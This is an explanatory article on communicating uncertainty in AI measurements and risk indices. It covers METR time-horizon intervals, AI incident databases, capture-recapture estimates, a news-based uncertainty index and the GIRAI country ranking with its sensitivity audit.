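# Communicating uncertainty in AI risk indices and forecasts

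## What a headline figure claims, and where its uncertainty comes from

Researchers, companies and governments use numbers to describe how capable artificial intelligence has become and how much harm it might do. They count incidents, score countries or companies, test AI models on sets of tasks, or ask experts how likely a catastrophe is and in what year machines will be able to do most research. The result usually reaches the public as one number, the headline figure. Its makers compute it from inputs (test results, records, judgments), and careful makers also publish a band, which gives a lower and an upper value on either side of it. Bands that look alike on a chart can mean different things, and most account for only some of the ways the number could be wrong.

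In December 2025, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models, published a much-quoted estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. It put the model's 50% time horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which METR estimates that a model succeeds half the time. It does not measure how long the model can work alone, and models usually finish such tasks much faster than people do.

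METR got the band by bootstrapping, which means recomputing the figure on many random resamples of its own tasks. METR (2026), a January note on the limits of the method, explains the lower end: in 2.5% of such random draws, some harder than others, the calculation would return less than 1 hour 49 minutes. The note's author, who helped invent the measure, has "no idea" whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5, so giving the lower end to the minute adds no information.

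The band also does not apply to other kinds of work, such as visual computer use, where the same note puts time horizons at 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. METR thought the upper end of the band, above 20 hours, was probably noise from limited test data, so the band does not represent METR's own opinion of where the true value lies. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that explanation in its text, but only the five-hour figure in its title. Six weeks after the first estimate, METR (2026) reran the model on a larger set of tasks and got 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to about 12 hours.

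### Measurements, composite indices and forecasts

METR's figure is a measurement of something that exists now, so it is wrong if a better measurement of the same thing gives a different result. That test works fairly well for the number of tigers in India, an example van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019) use in their review, *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, though they point out that even there someone has to define a tiger. A time horizon needs much more defining, since it depends on the set of tasks used. When METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, its estimate for one version of OpenAI's GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, just below the old interval's lower bound of 4.0. METR thinks it likely that the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which would mean that the quantity being measured also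 changed a little. Part of the drop may be a corrected error and part a changed definition, and the two are hard to separate.

A composite index is a score that combines several rescaled indicators, using weights its makers choose. Nobody can check a score for "AI preparedness" against a true value, because no such quantity exists. The score can still be wrong if an indicator is false or out of date, or if the ranking depends on a weight that nobody can defend. Suppose country A scores 80 for its AI laws and 40 for its capacity to test models, while country B scores 55 and 60. With equal weights, A leads by 60 to 57.5. If laws get 40% of the weight and testing gets 60%, B leads by 58 to 56. Both calculations are correct, but a reader who sees only the ranks cannot tell that the order depends on the weights.

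A forecast can only be tested later, and often only weakly. If a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance and it happens, that alone does not refute the forecast. Checking calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur, takes many forecasts. The same is true of ranges. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, predicted the longest time horizon that any model would have by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, her 20th percentile about 15 and her 80th about 40. She therefore gave the range from 15 to 40 hours a 60% probability, and even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 60% ranges would miss two times in five. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) already judged her forecasts for software much too conservative.

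A forecast can also be scored only if the quantity it predicts can still be measured when the date arrives. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts its estimates, has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite. Cotra's median and 80th percentile are both above 16 hours. METR has since published an updated plot with much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but a value measured on new tasks is not quite the value Cotra was forecasting.

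### Where the uncertainty comes from

Van der Bles and colleagues list four broad reasons why a scientific number may be uncertain: variation within a sample, inadequate measurement, limited knowledge of the underlying process, and disagreement among experts. AI figures need a longer list because the field moves quickly and companies keep much of the evidence private.

A familiar source of uncertainty is small sample size. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's January suite would take a person eight hours or more, so a few successes can change a strong model's result. Measurement error also affects these tasks, because METR had timed human attempts for only five of the 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. In a March analysis of its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reckons that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length.

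Another source of uncertainty is coverage, the share of the relevant cases, models, countries or tasks that the inputs include. METR's original suite consists mainly of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that a program can grade. Newsroom America reports that when METR added work that calls for judgment and asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. That result would be hard to predict from a time horizon based on software tasks that a program can grade.

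Sometimes outsiders are not allowed to see the inputs behind a headline figure. In the autumn of 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's main estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk.

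The choice of model, the formula that turns inputs into the figure, adds further uncertainty. METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human, so every tenfold increase in time adds the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, instead estimated the curve's shape from the data and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. If so, an AI's time horizon can rise from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The choice of model affects forecasts more, because they extend the curve beyond the data. METR notes that in one model of AI timelines, a single parameter can move the arrival of the first fully automated coder between 2028 and 2050.

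Experts disagree even about the direction of the error. Cotra thought she had been too cautious about software. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolating METR's chart greatly overstates the length of real research tasks an AI can complete, based on data about AI use inside OpenAI and Google.

Finally, a figure can go out of date after the data are collected. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR put its time horizon at about 12 hours. The earlier figure was still a fair estimate for Opus 4.5, but no longer for the best available AI. Economic statistics have a milder form of this problem. Van der Bles and colleagues describe how the British statistics office bases its first estimate of economic output on about 60% of the eventual sample and revises it as the rest arrives. Those revisions improve the estimate for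 that quarter, but more data on an older AI model would not help a reader who mistakes it for the current one.

METR's interval for Opus 4.5 accounts for only the first of these seven sources, the chance involved in which tasks and attempts were sampled. Leaving out the other six matters less than it might seem, because METR considers task selection the most important source of uncertainty. The alternative analyses it tried in March also generally gave values inside the published intervals, largely because those intervals are so wide. The omission would matter more if the intervals were narrow.

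### Confidence, credible and prediction intervals

Statisticians use several kinds of interval, and an invented example shows how they differ. A tester picks ten tasks at random from a large pool, and a model passes eight of them. The tester wants to estimate the model's pass rate on the whole pool.

A confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that, if its assumptions hold, would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated samples. For eight passes on ten tasks, Wilson's formula, a standard method, gives a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 94%. If a tester repeated the exercise many times with fresh sets of ten tasks and calculated a new interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true pass rate. The method does not give the probability that this particular interval contains it.

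A credible interval is a range that contains the true value with a stated probability, given a model, a prior (what the analyst believed before seeing the data) and the data. An analyst who starts by treating every pass rate as equally likely ends with a Beta(9, 3) distribution and a 95% credible interval from 48% to 94%. This is nearly the same range as the confidence interval, but the analyst can now say that the rate has a 95% probability of lying within it. The result depends on the prior. If the analyst's prior also includes four passes and four failures by a similar earlier model, the distribution becomes Beta(13, 7) and the interval runs from 43% to 84%. In an example that van der Bles and colleagues reproduce, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change words its range for global temperature as a credible interval, saying that the temperature lies within it with 90% probability.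 A credible interval can also take account of prior knowledge such as METR's doubt about the 20-hour end of its own band, which a bootstrap confidence interval leaves out.

A prediction interval is a range meant to contain a future observation with a stated probability. Suppose the same model attempts ten more random tasks. Starting from the Beta(9, 3) distribution, the probability that it passes between four and ten of them is about 98%, while the probability for five to ten is only 94%. As a share, the four-to-ten range is 40% to 100%, which is wider than either range for the underlying rate because it includes the luck of the next ten tasks as well as the uncertainty about the rate. The Bank of England draws its forecasts of economic growth as a fan on the same principle, and expects growth in any given quarter to fall inside the fan 90 times out of 100. Cotra's 15 to 40 hours was also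 a prediction interval, with a stated probability of 60%.

The spread of experts' answers is none of these, although charts often draw it as a band. Van der Bles and colleagues quote Barack Obama's account of a meeting about whether Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Pakistan. Some officers put the chance at 30 or 40%, others at 80 or 90%, and Obama called it 50–50. The span from 30 to 90% showed how much the officers disagreed. It had no stated chance of containing the answer, which was either yes or no. Asking more people makes the median answer steadier, but it does not make the spread shrink towards the truth or correct a mistake that the whole group shares.

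### A narrow band around the wrong value

More data shrink a confidence interval, and many readers take a narrow interval as a sign of quality. That inference fails when the sample does not resemble the population. Imagine a country with 100,000 firms, of which 10% have had a serious AI incident in the past year. A survey goes to all of them. Firms that had an incident care about the subject, and 30% of them reply; of the others, 10% do. With $p$ for the true share and $a$ and $b$ for the two response rates, the share among those who reply is

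$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b} = \frac{0.10 \times 0.30}{0.10 \times 0.30 + 0.90 \times 0.10} = 0.25.$$

Of the survey's 12,000 replies, 3,000 report an incident, so its headline figure is 25%, with the usual 95% confidence interval of 24.2 to 25.8%. The true rate is 10%. If a hundred times as many firms replied in the same pattern, the interval would narrow to between 24.9 and 25.1%, because its width falls with the square root of the sample size. The error of 15 percentage points would remain, because it doesn't depend on sample size. A random sample of 100 firms that all answer, ten of them reporting an incident, would give a much wider interval, from about 6 to 17%, but that interval would contain the true rate.

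An analyst could be stricter and assume nothing about the 88,000 firms that didn't respond. The true share could then be anywhere from 3%, if none of them had an incident, to 91%, if all of them did. The economist Charles Manski has developed bounds of this kind for official statistics. They don't overstate what the data show, but they are often too wide to use. Their width shows how much the narrower range depends on its assumption about non-respondents.

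Van der Bles and colleagues cite two survey estimates of violent deaths in Iraq between the 2003 invasion and June 2006. One was 601,027, with a 95% interval from 426,369 to 793,663, and the other was 151,000, with a range from 104,000 to 223,000. The two ranges do not overlap. If both surveys measured the same quantity, at least one range excludes the true value, and chance in sampling is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Van der Bles and colleagues warn that error from unrepresentative samples or inaccurate answers may be larger than sampling error and is harder to quantify.

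### Direct and indirect uncertainty

Van der Bles and colleagues separate two levels of uncertainty because some doubts are hard to express as a range. Direct uncertainty concerns the fact, number or hypothesis itself, and a writer can express it as an interval, a probability or a phrase such as "roughly". Indirect uncertainty concerns the quality of the underlying knowledge, and usually appears as a list of caveats or a grade. In a criminal trial, uncertainty about how strongly a DNA match points to the suspect is direct, while uncertainty about whether the laboratory contaminated the sample is indirect.

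Medicine reports an uncertainty interval alongside a grade for the quality of the evidence. One review of immunotherapy gives a hazard ratio of 0.94 (a 6% lower risk of dying over a given period), with a 95% interval from 0.83 to 1.06, and grades this as "high-quality evidence". The interval includes 1, so the treatment may have no effect, and the high grade means the interval deserves trust. With a low grade, the same interval would deserve less trust. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change likewise uses one scale for likelihood and another for confidence in the science.

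Readers can be confused when an institution uses one rating for both the size of a harm and the strength of the evidence for it. The International Agency for Research on Cancer puts processed meat and cigarettes in the same category, "carcinogenic to humans", because the evidence for a link is about equally strong. The category doesn't measure the size of the danger, which differs enormously between the two. A rating of AI risk can cause the same confusion if "high" can mean either a large harm or a well-documented one.

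Analysts can sometimes convert indirect uncertainty into direct uncertainty. Van der Bles and colleagues describe work in which experts judged how much the flaws of medical studies might have biased the results, and the intervals were widened accordingly. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a re-analysis on the forum LessWrong, does something similar for METR's figures. It carries the uncertainty about human completion times through the whole calculation, which widens the intervals for individual models by 14%. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but including it in the intervals would require first judging how likely such an error is.

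Outsiders cannot attempt the conversion for METR's study of Anthropic. The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 would be the same if Anthropic had published everything. METR described the indirect uncertainty in words, with a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions by saying that the details would help others speed up. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

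## Counts of AI incidents and news reports

A count of AI incidents requires no fitted curve or panel of experts. The best-known count comes from the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public archive that opened in 2020. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, gives the database's totals as 362 incidents for 2025 and 233 for 2024, an increase of 55%. That increase does not by itself show that AI did 55% more harm in 2025, because the totals also depend on how events become entries in the database.

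### From an event to an entry

An incident can reach the database only after someone notices the harm and a journalist, court, regulator or company publishes an account of it. Anyone may then submit that account, but few people do. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counts 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 (84%) came from 123 named contributors.

An editor decides what to do with each submission. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) contains the current rules, which date from 1 October 2026. The editor asks whether there was a specific event, whether the source identifies an AI system, and whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. There must also be actual harm or a credible near miss, and at least one source that supports the essentials. Forecasts, failed benchmark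 tests and routine outages normally don't qualify. The editor can record a near miss if a robot behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down.

An accepted event gets an incident number, and the editor adds later articles about it to the same entry. If a local paper reports that a robotaxi blocked an ambulance, and a later article covers a regulator's investigation, the database holds two reports but one incident. The editor dates the entry by when the event happened, if the sources show it, rather than by when the news appeared.

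Entries in an incident count can represent very different amounts of harm. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) cites an estimate that xAI's chatbot Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour during a wave of abuse that began in late December 2025. Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to open a separate entry for every image in a campaign, so a campaign with thousands of victims may count as one incident, the same as a single flawed court filing.

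The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a second count, which is almost entirely automatic. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the count starts from Event Registry, a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups articles about the same occurrence into "events". About 1,000 events a day concern AI. A small language model discards those that seem unrelated to any harm, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where AI led to actual harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could. The models then classify the individual articles, and each event takes the most common label among its articles, so an "incident" becomes a hazard if two of its three articles are classified as hazards. Finally, another model compares each new case with the ten most similar existing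 entries and merges it with one of them if they match.

The OECD's software gathers articles for four days after an event, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to be counted as separate events. A lawsuit filed a month after the harm would add nothing to the AIID's total but could increase the OECD's by one.

The automatic method produces far larger numbers. Stanford HAI reports 435 incidents for January 2026, the highest monthly count so far, and a six-month average of 326. The front page of the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* showed about 18,935 incidents and hazards when the newest entry was dated 10 November 2026, and about 19,533 when the newest was dated 1 December, an increase of about 28 per day.

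The hazard category includes many items that an AIID editor would reject. The November entries include Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre components, and a prediction by the head of Germany's employment agency that AI may eliminate 800,000 jobs over 15 years. Some of the automatic labels are also wrong. According to one summary, AI-assisted attacks in Hyderabad resulted in significant financial fraud, but the case is labelled a hazard, with the explanation that no harm has occurred yet.

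Even two databases with human editors can differ widely in their counts. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compared the AIID with AIAAIC, a similar public collection that also accepts "controversies". On the same day in May 2024, the AIID had 657 incidents and AIAAIC had 905.

### Why a total can rise

Leaving duplicates aside, the number of entries for a year is a product of four quantities:

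$$R = U \times h \times p \times q$$

Here $U$ is the amount of AI use, $h$ the number of harmful events per unit of use, $p$ the share of those events reported publicly, and $q$ the share of reported events that end up in the database. A rise of about 55% in the total could mean that use doubled while harm per use fell by 22%, since 2 × 0.78 is 1.56. It could also mean that use and harm per use stayed the same while the share of events reported publicly rose from 10% to 15.5%.

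Daniel Atherton, who edits the AIID and co-wrote its guide, told Booth that the rise partly reflects greater media scrutiny of AI.

Counts also depend on how much editors search for incidents. Between February and April 2026 the database gained 109 entries, and Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that many came from his searches of Balkan and other southeastern European media for cases that editors had missed. At least eight of the 109 concern events from 2024, so that year's total rose more than a year after it ended. Stanford HAI therefore warns that its published totals may not match the live database.

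Gaps in data collection can also make a later rise look steeper. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) attributes a drop in the number of reports the AIID took in during 2022 to a limitation in data collection, not to fewer incidents. Booth's article uses 2022 as the baseline for several increases, including an eightfold rise in reports of malicious use. If editors have not since filled the gap, the low baseline exaggerates that growth.

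In November 2024, the OECD replaced its older machine-learning classifiers with language models, and it has been re-annotating earlier entries with the new method. Until it finishes, a chart that covers dates before and after the change mixes two definitions of an incident.

Stanford HAI points out that the AIID and the OECD monitor both show a sharp increase. This makes it less likely that an error in only one database explains the increase, but greater press attention could still have raised both totals.

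Dividing the number of incidents by a measure of use can separate some of these causes. The AI Incident Database gives the example of aviation, where deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. Dividing by miles removes the effect of growth in flying. For AI, the equivalent might be miles driven by automated cars, conversations with chatbots or applications screened by hiring software. Each kind of harm needs its own measure of use, and companies hold much of the data.

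Dividing the count by use still leaves $h \times p \times q$, so a change in reporting can look like a change in safety. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compares an index of incidents with AI use, and reporting can distort that comparison in two ways. When AI attracts more attention, the press reports more incidents, so the count rises along with use for reasons unrelated to danger. As AI becomes routine, each incident attracts less coverage. The paper suggests that this second effect is probably much larger than the first. If so, incidents per unit of use could appear to fall while the true rate stayed level.

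Incident counts can also be divided by the volume of AI news. The OECD notes on its front page that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The falling share is a reason not to treat the rising count as proof of rising danger. It is only weak evidence of falling danger, because a boom in stories about product launches and share prices would lower the share even if harm per use were increasing. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage, which can likewise fall while the number of reports on that theme grows.

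*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses more elaborate corrections from epidemiology. Its model assumes that the expected count grows in proportion to a proxy for AI use, and it adjusts recent months for reports that have not yet arrived. The paper still presents its results as patterns of reporting, not true incident rates, because the AIID under-represents minor events and the paper's measures of AI use are imperfect. No denominator corrects for a change in the classification rule, which requires either reclassifying old events under the new rule, as the OECD is doing, or applying both rules to the same months and comparing the results.

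### An exact count of an unknown share

The figure of 362 has no sampling error because it includes every 2025 entry that existed when Stanford HAI took its data. The count could still vary by chance from year to year. If entries arose independently at a constant rate, the usual 95% interval would be about 325 to 399. The 2024 total is far below that range, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the rise.

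That interval treats press coverage and the editors' decisions as fixed. It does not account for events that nobody reported, and the resulting error could be many times the interval's width. Collecting more records in the same way would not remove this error, just as more responses would not have corrected the survey in which firms with incidents replied more often.

The missing events are also unlikely to resemble the recorded ones. Atherton and McGregor expect the AIID to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting. They expect it to under-represent harms to marginalised groups, harms inside private organisations and harms that occur through routine administration. Mandatory reporting will fill only part of the gap because, as Booth notes, European and Californian law requires developers to report only the most serious incidents.

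*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, links OpenAI to more of them than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. Both companies' products are widely used and get a lot of press coverage, and the study warns that media-based databases over-represent large English-speaking companies. According to Booth, more than a third of the AIID's incidents since 2023 involve an unknown developer, so a ranking by developer leaves those incidents out. Atherton and McGregor advise against presenting counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure and a clear account of coverage bias.

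### Estimating the events that nobody recorded

Biologists face a similar problem when they count animals. They use a method called capture-recapture, in which they catch some animals, tag and release them, and later see how many in a second catch carry tags. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains the reasoning behind this method, which can be applied to any two lists.

Suppose one database lists 200 AI incidents from a given year, a second lists 150, and 60 appear in both. These numbers are invented, and nobody appears to have published such an estimate for AI incidents. The second database found 60 of the first one's 200 incidents, or 30%. If it found 30% of all incidents too, its 150 entries are 30% of the total, which gives

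$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{200 \times 150}{60} = 500,$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the lengths of the lists and $m$ is the overlap. Together the databases contain 290 different incidents, so about 210 escaped both. A standard formula puts the 95% confidence interval at roughly 417 to 576.

If the second list contains 30% of the incidents on the first, it can be assumed to contain 30% of all incidents only if the lists are independent, meaning that an incident's presence on one does not change its chance of being on the other. Two databases compiled from the same newspapers violate this assumption, because a widely covered incident is likely to be on both lists and one that no newspaper covered will be on neither. This inflates the overlap, and because the estimate of total incidents is calculated by dividing by the overlap, it comes out too low.

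Suppose there were 1,000 incidents and newspapers covered 500 of them. The first database includes 40% of the covered incidents and the second includes 30%, independently of each other. Their lists again have 200 and 150 entries, and they share 60 (12% of 500). The formula gives an estimate of 500, which is the number of incidents newspapers covered, and the true total lies far outside the confidence interval. If both databases are also more likely to include front-page stories, the overlap grows and the estimate falls further. With 90 shared incidents, it would be 333.

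Other errors make the estimate too high. If whoever compares the lists misses 20 shared incidents because their titles or dates differ, the overlap drops to 40 and the estimate rises to 750. The overlap can also be too small if the lists specialise in different languages or kinds of harm. For the AIID and the OECD monitor, shared sources are the more obvious worry, since *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* says the two probably draw on substantially overlapping sources. The two also define incidents differently, so some cases could never appear on both.

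Compilers of aviation data recently gave up on the method for a related reason. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) describes a plan to compare its collection of accidents with two global archives and estimate how many events all three had missed. The compilers dropped the plan because they had already fed both archives into their collection, so the overlap would have measured their software rather than an independent search. They add that modelling the dependence between the lists would not fix this problem.

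### A news index of economic uncertainty

Some news-based series track articles rather than events. The economist Juan Reyes's monthly *AI Uncertainty (AIU) Index* (2026) tracks articles that mention AI, the economy and uncertainty together. Reyes draws them from leading American, British and European outlets through Factiva, a commercial news archive, and scales the index so that its average for 2016 to 2022 is 100. A value of 200 therefore means twice the average for those years, most of which came before ChatGPT.

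The *AI Uncertainty Index* measures how much newspapers discuss uncertainty about AI's economic effects. ESCoE, the British research centre that hosts the index, distinguishes this from broader discussion of innovation or technology. The index does not measure the level of risk. It could rise after a month of columns about the future of office jobs, even if no AI system had become more dangerous, and a serious security failure might leave it unchanged if reporters saw no economic angle.

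Discussion of AI uncertainty may itself affect the economy. In *The macroeconomic effects of AI uncertainty* (2026), Reyes finds that the AI uncertainty index rises sharply around the time of notable AI developments and has only a limited correlation with established measures of economic uncertainty. He estimates that unexpected increases in AI uncertainty lower share prices, hours worked and wages, with smaller and shorter-lived effects on employment and output.

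Reyes notes that a zero means no article from the selected outlets passed all three keyword filters that month, and that it does not indicate missing data. An analyst who mistook it for a gap and imputed a value, for example by averaging the neighbouring months, would replace a real observation with a guess. But a zero is not evidence that people felt certain about AI's economic effects that month.

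Reyes also warns that Factiva updates its archive periodically and that his series uses articles retrieved as of January 2026. The same search run later could return different values for past months, so a quoted value needs its retrieval date.

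## Composite indices of countries and AI systems

An incident count adds one for every accepted event. A composite index is harder to construct because it combines things that share no unit, such as a law against algorithmic discrimination and the price of a smartphone. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) does this for 135 countries and jurisdictions, and ranks Norway first and South Sudan last.

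The Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI) rates how countries govern AI, not how likely AI is to harm their residents. Adeleke and colleagues record which laws, programmes and civic initiatives exist and what they contain, but do not assess whether these work or how AI affects human rights in practice. A country can therefore score high for thorough laws while its companies build hazardous systems, or score low even if it has hardly any AI and its residents face little danger from it.

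### From evidence to a score

A network of more than 160 researchers, reviewers and partner institutions gathered public evidence covering November 2023 to the end of September 2025. They assessed 376 "frameworks" (laws, policies, strategies and guidelines), 828 government initiatives and 615 civil-society initiatives.

Researchers then scored the evidence. A country can earn up to 22 points on each of 17 policy topics, such as children's rights or public procurement, with up to 16 for its frameworks and 6 for its initiatives. Up to 12 of the 16 framework points depend on the type of document. A guideline earns 7, for example, and a draft earns 1. The other 4 depend on factors such as public consultation and how much of the topic the document covers.

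Some of these rules can have odd effects. For example, if researchers record two frameworks on one topic, the country gets the average of their scores, so it can lose points by doing more. A country with one comprehensive law worth the full 16 points would see its framework score fall to 9.5 if its government then published a draft worth 3.

Another 15 indicators come from existing datasets and describe background conditions, including the rule of law, cybersecurity and the share of electricity from low-carbon sources. To put them on one scale, Adeleke and colleagues use min-max rescaling, which gives the worst country 0 and the best 100:

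$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

A country's score then depends on other countries' results. If the raw values run from 20 to 80, a country with a raw value of 50 gets a score of 50. If the worst country improves from 20 to 40, the same raw value gives a score of only 25. The policy topics avoid this problem because their scale has fixed ends, so 11 of the 22 points always gives a score of 50.

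The rescaled indicators form three pillars: AI policy ($P$), civil-society engagement ($C$) and background conditions ($E$). Adeleke and colleagues average each pillar over five subject areas and combine the results as

$$\text{GIRAI} = (0.6P + 0.1C + 0.3E) \times u,$$

where $u$ is a penalty for governments that have used AI in ways the index classes as unacceptable, such as social scoring. One documented case multiplies the score by 0.96, two by 0.93, three by 0.91, and four or more by 0.90. A country with 50 for policy, 20 for civil society and 80 for background conditions has a raw score of 56. One case would reduce it to 53.8 and four cases to 50.4.

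The penalty affects 35 countries and depends on public documentation, so it has the same weakness as an incident count. A government that hides its surveillance and silences its press may escape a deduction that a more open country receives. Adeleke and colleagues acknowledge that evidence may be scarce where civil society is weak or access to information is restricted.

The index's team set the weights by judgment. For the first edition, in 2024, each member divided 100 points among the pillars, considering both the importance of each pillar and the reliability of its data. The team then adapted the result to the new structure. Civil society gets only 10% partly because data on it vary so much between countries, so the weight does not simply reflect how much civil society matters. The team hopes to raise it as the data improve. The method has changed so much since 2024 that Adeleke and colleagues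 do not compare overall scores between the two editions.

### Filling in missing data

Suppose an index is the plain average of four components, each scored from 0 to 100, and a country has 60, 70 and 80 on three of them but no data for the fourth. Leaving out the fourth component gives an overall score of 70, as does filling the gap with the average of the other three. But the complete score could be anything from 52.5 to 77.5, depending on the missing value. These are worst-case bounds, like those for the firms that did not answer the survey on AI incidents. If similar countries average 40 on the missing component, filling the gap with their average gives 62.5.

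When a figure is missing, GIRAI uses an earlier one from the same source if it exists. Usually it doesn't, and GIRAI fills the gap with the average for countries in the same region and income group. GIRAI argues that leaving the gap open amounts to filling it with the country's own average on other indicators, which measure different things. That is a good argument for using similar countries, but it doesn't make the filled-in value reliable.

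A missing value can be estimated from the average of similar countries, but the reliability of the estimate depends on why the value is missing. *Step 3 (Part II): Missing data* (Domínguez-Torreiro, 2019), a set of European Commission training slides, lists the three standard possibilities: pure chance, reasons that the recorded data explain, and reasons connected with the missing value itself. The average works reasonably well if region and income explain why the value is missing. It makes a country look better than it is if, for example, a government that suppresses trade unions also keeps out the people who survey labour rights.

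The formula can be used to calculate how much a missing value could change a country's GIRAI score. The indicator for labour rights carries 3% of the total weight, and 19 of the 135 countries have no value for it. Their missing values could each move the country's score by up to 3 points before any penalty. Palestine lacks 8 of the 15 background indicators. These carry about 13 to 19% of the total weight, depending on which eight are missing, so worst-case bounds on Palestine's raw score would be about 13 to 19 points apart.

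The background indicators cover 96% of countries on average, so most countries have few gaps in their data. An independent audit of the index compared the ranking with one that used no imputation and found little change for most countries. Palestine and Antigua and Barbuda moved by ten places or more, while Hong Kong, Oman and Ukraine moved by at least four. The audit could not rule out that the imputation method, rather than actual policy, influenced the results for Palestine and Antigua and Barbuda.

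### Recomputing the ranking 47 times

The audit also tested how much the ranking depends on other choices. It combined seven ways of rescaling, three sets of weights and two kinds of average to produce 42 rankings. Four more rankings use only countries' positions on the individual indicators and ignore the size of the gaps between countries. The last ranking compares countries in pairs, pillar by pillar. Each country therefore has 47 ranks, from which the audit derived a median rank and a rank interval, the range of ranks the country takes under different methods.

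A rank interval shows how much a country's position depends on the choices the auditors varied. Like the spread of experts' answers, it has no stated probability of containing a true value, because the 47 methods are not a random sample.

Ranks barely change for countries at the top and bottom but change a great deal for some in the middle. Adeleke and colleagues report that under linear models, 32.6% of countries shift by 5 places or fewer and 65.2% by 10 or fewer. Each of the 15 linear models rescales the indicators along a straight line, in one of five ways, and then takes ordinary weighted averages, using one of three sets of weights.

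The published intervals use even fewer results, because Adeleke and colleagues remove the highest and lowest of each country's 15 ranks and report the range of the remaining 13. The excluded models can differ by country. In the published table, the intervals span 5 places or fewer for 45 countries and 10 or fewer for 89. These counts almost exactly match the shares of 32.6% and 65.2%, so those percentages probably describe the intervals without the extreme ranks.

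| Country | Published rank | Published interval |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 1–1 |
| United Kingdom | 7 | 6–11 |
| United States | 27 | 21–33 |
| China | 42 | 40–72 |
| North Macedonia | 58 | 31–62 |
| South Africa | 77 | 48–79 |
| South Sudan | 135 | 135–135 |

China's published rank is near the favourable end of its interval, while South Africa's is near the unfavourable end. The weights are the likely reason, since they affected ranks more than the choice of linear rescaling method did. Equal weights would raise civil society's share from 10% to a third and cut government policy's share from 60% to a third. This would lower the score of a country with many government AI policies but a weak civil society.

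Adeleke and colleagues say they restrict the intervals to linear models because the results are easier to interpret and because these models are consistent with how they designed the index. The second reason is a persuasive argument for excluding rankings that ignore the index's pillars and weights, because such rankings hardly measure the same concept.

It is less persuasive for the geometric average, the choice that changed the ranking most. A geometric average multiplies the components instead of adding them, so one very low value lowers the result more. The audit added 50 to each pillar before multiplying and subtracted 50 afterwards, to reduce the effect of zeros. A country with 80 for policy, 0 for civil society and 80 for background conditions would score 72 on the ordinary weighted average, ahead of a country with 70 on all three. With the audit's geometric average, it would score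 68 and fall behind.

Whether good laws can make up for a missing civil society is a political question on which informed people disagree. Adeleke and colleagues treat the answer as settled by leaving the geometric average out of their published intervals. They defend the ordinary average by arguing that AI governance is young and many countries still have zeros, which multiplication would penalize severely. That is a reasonable case for their headline figure, but the published interval doesn't show readers who disagree how much a country's score would change under the geometric average.

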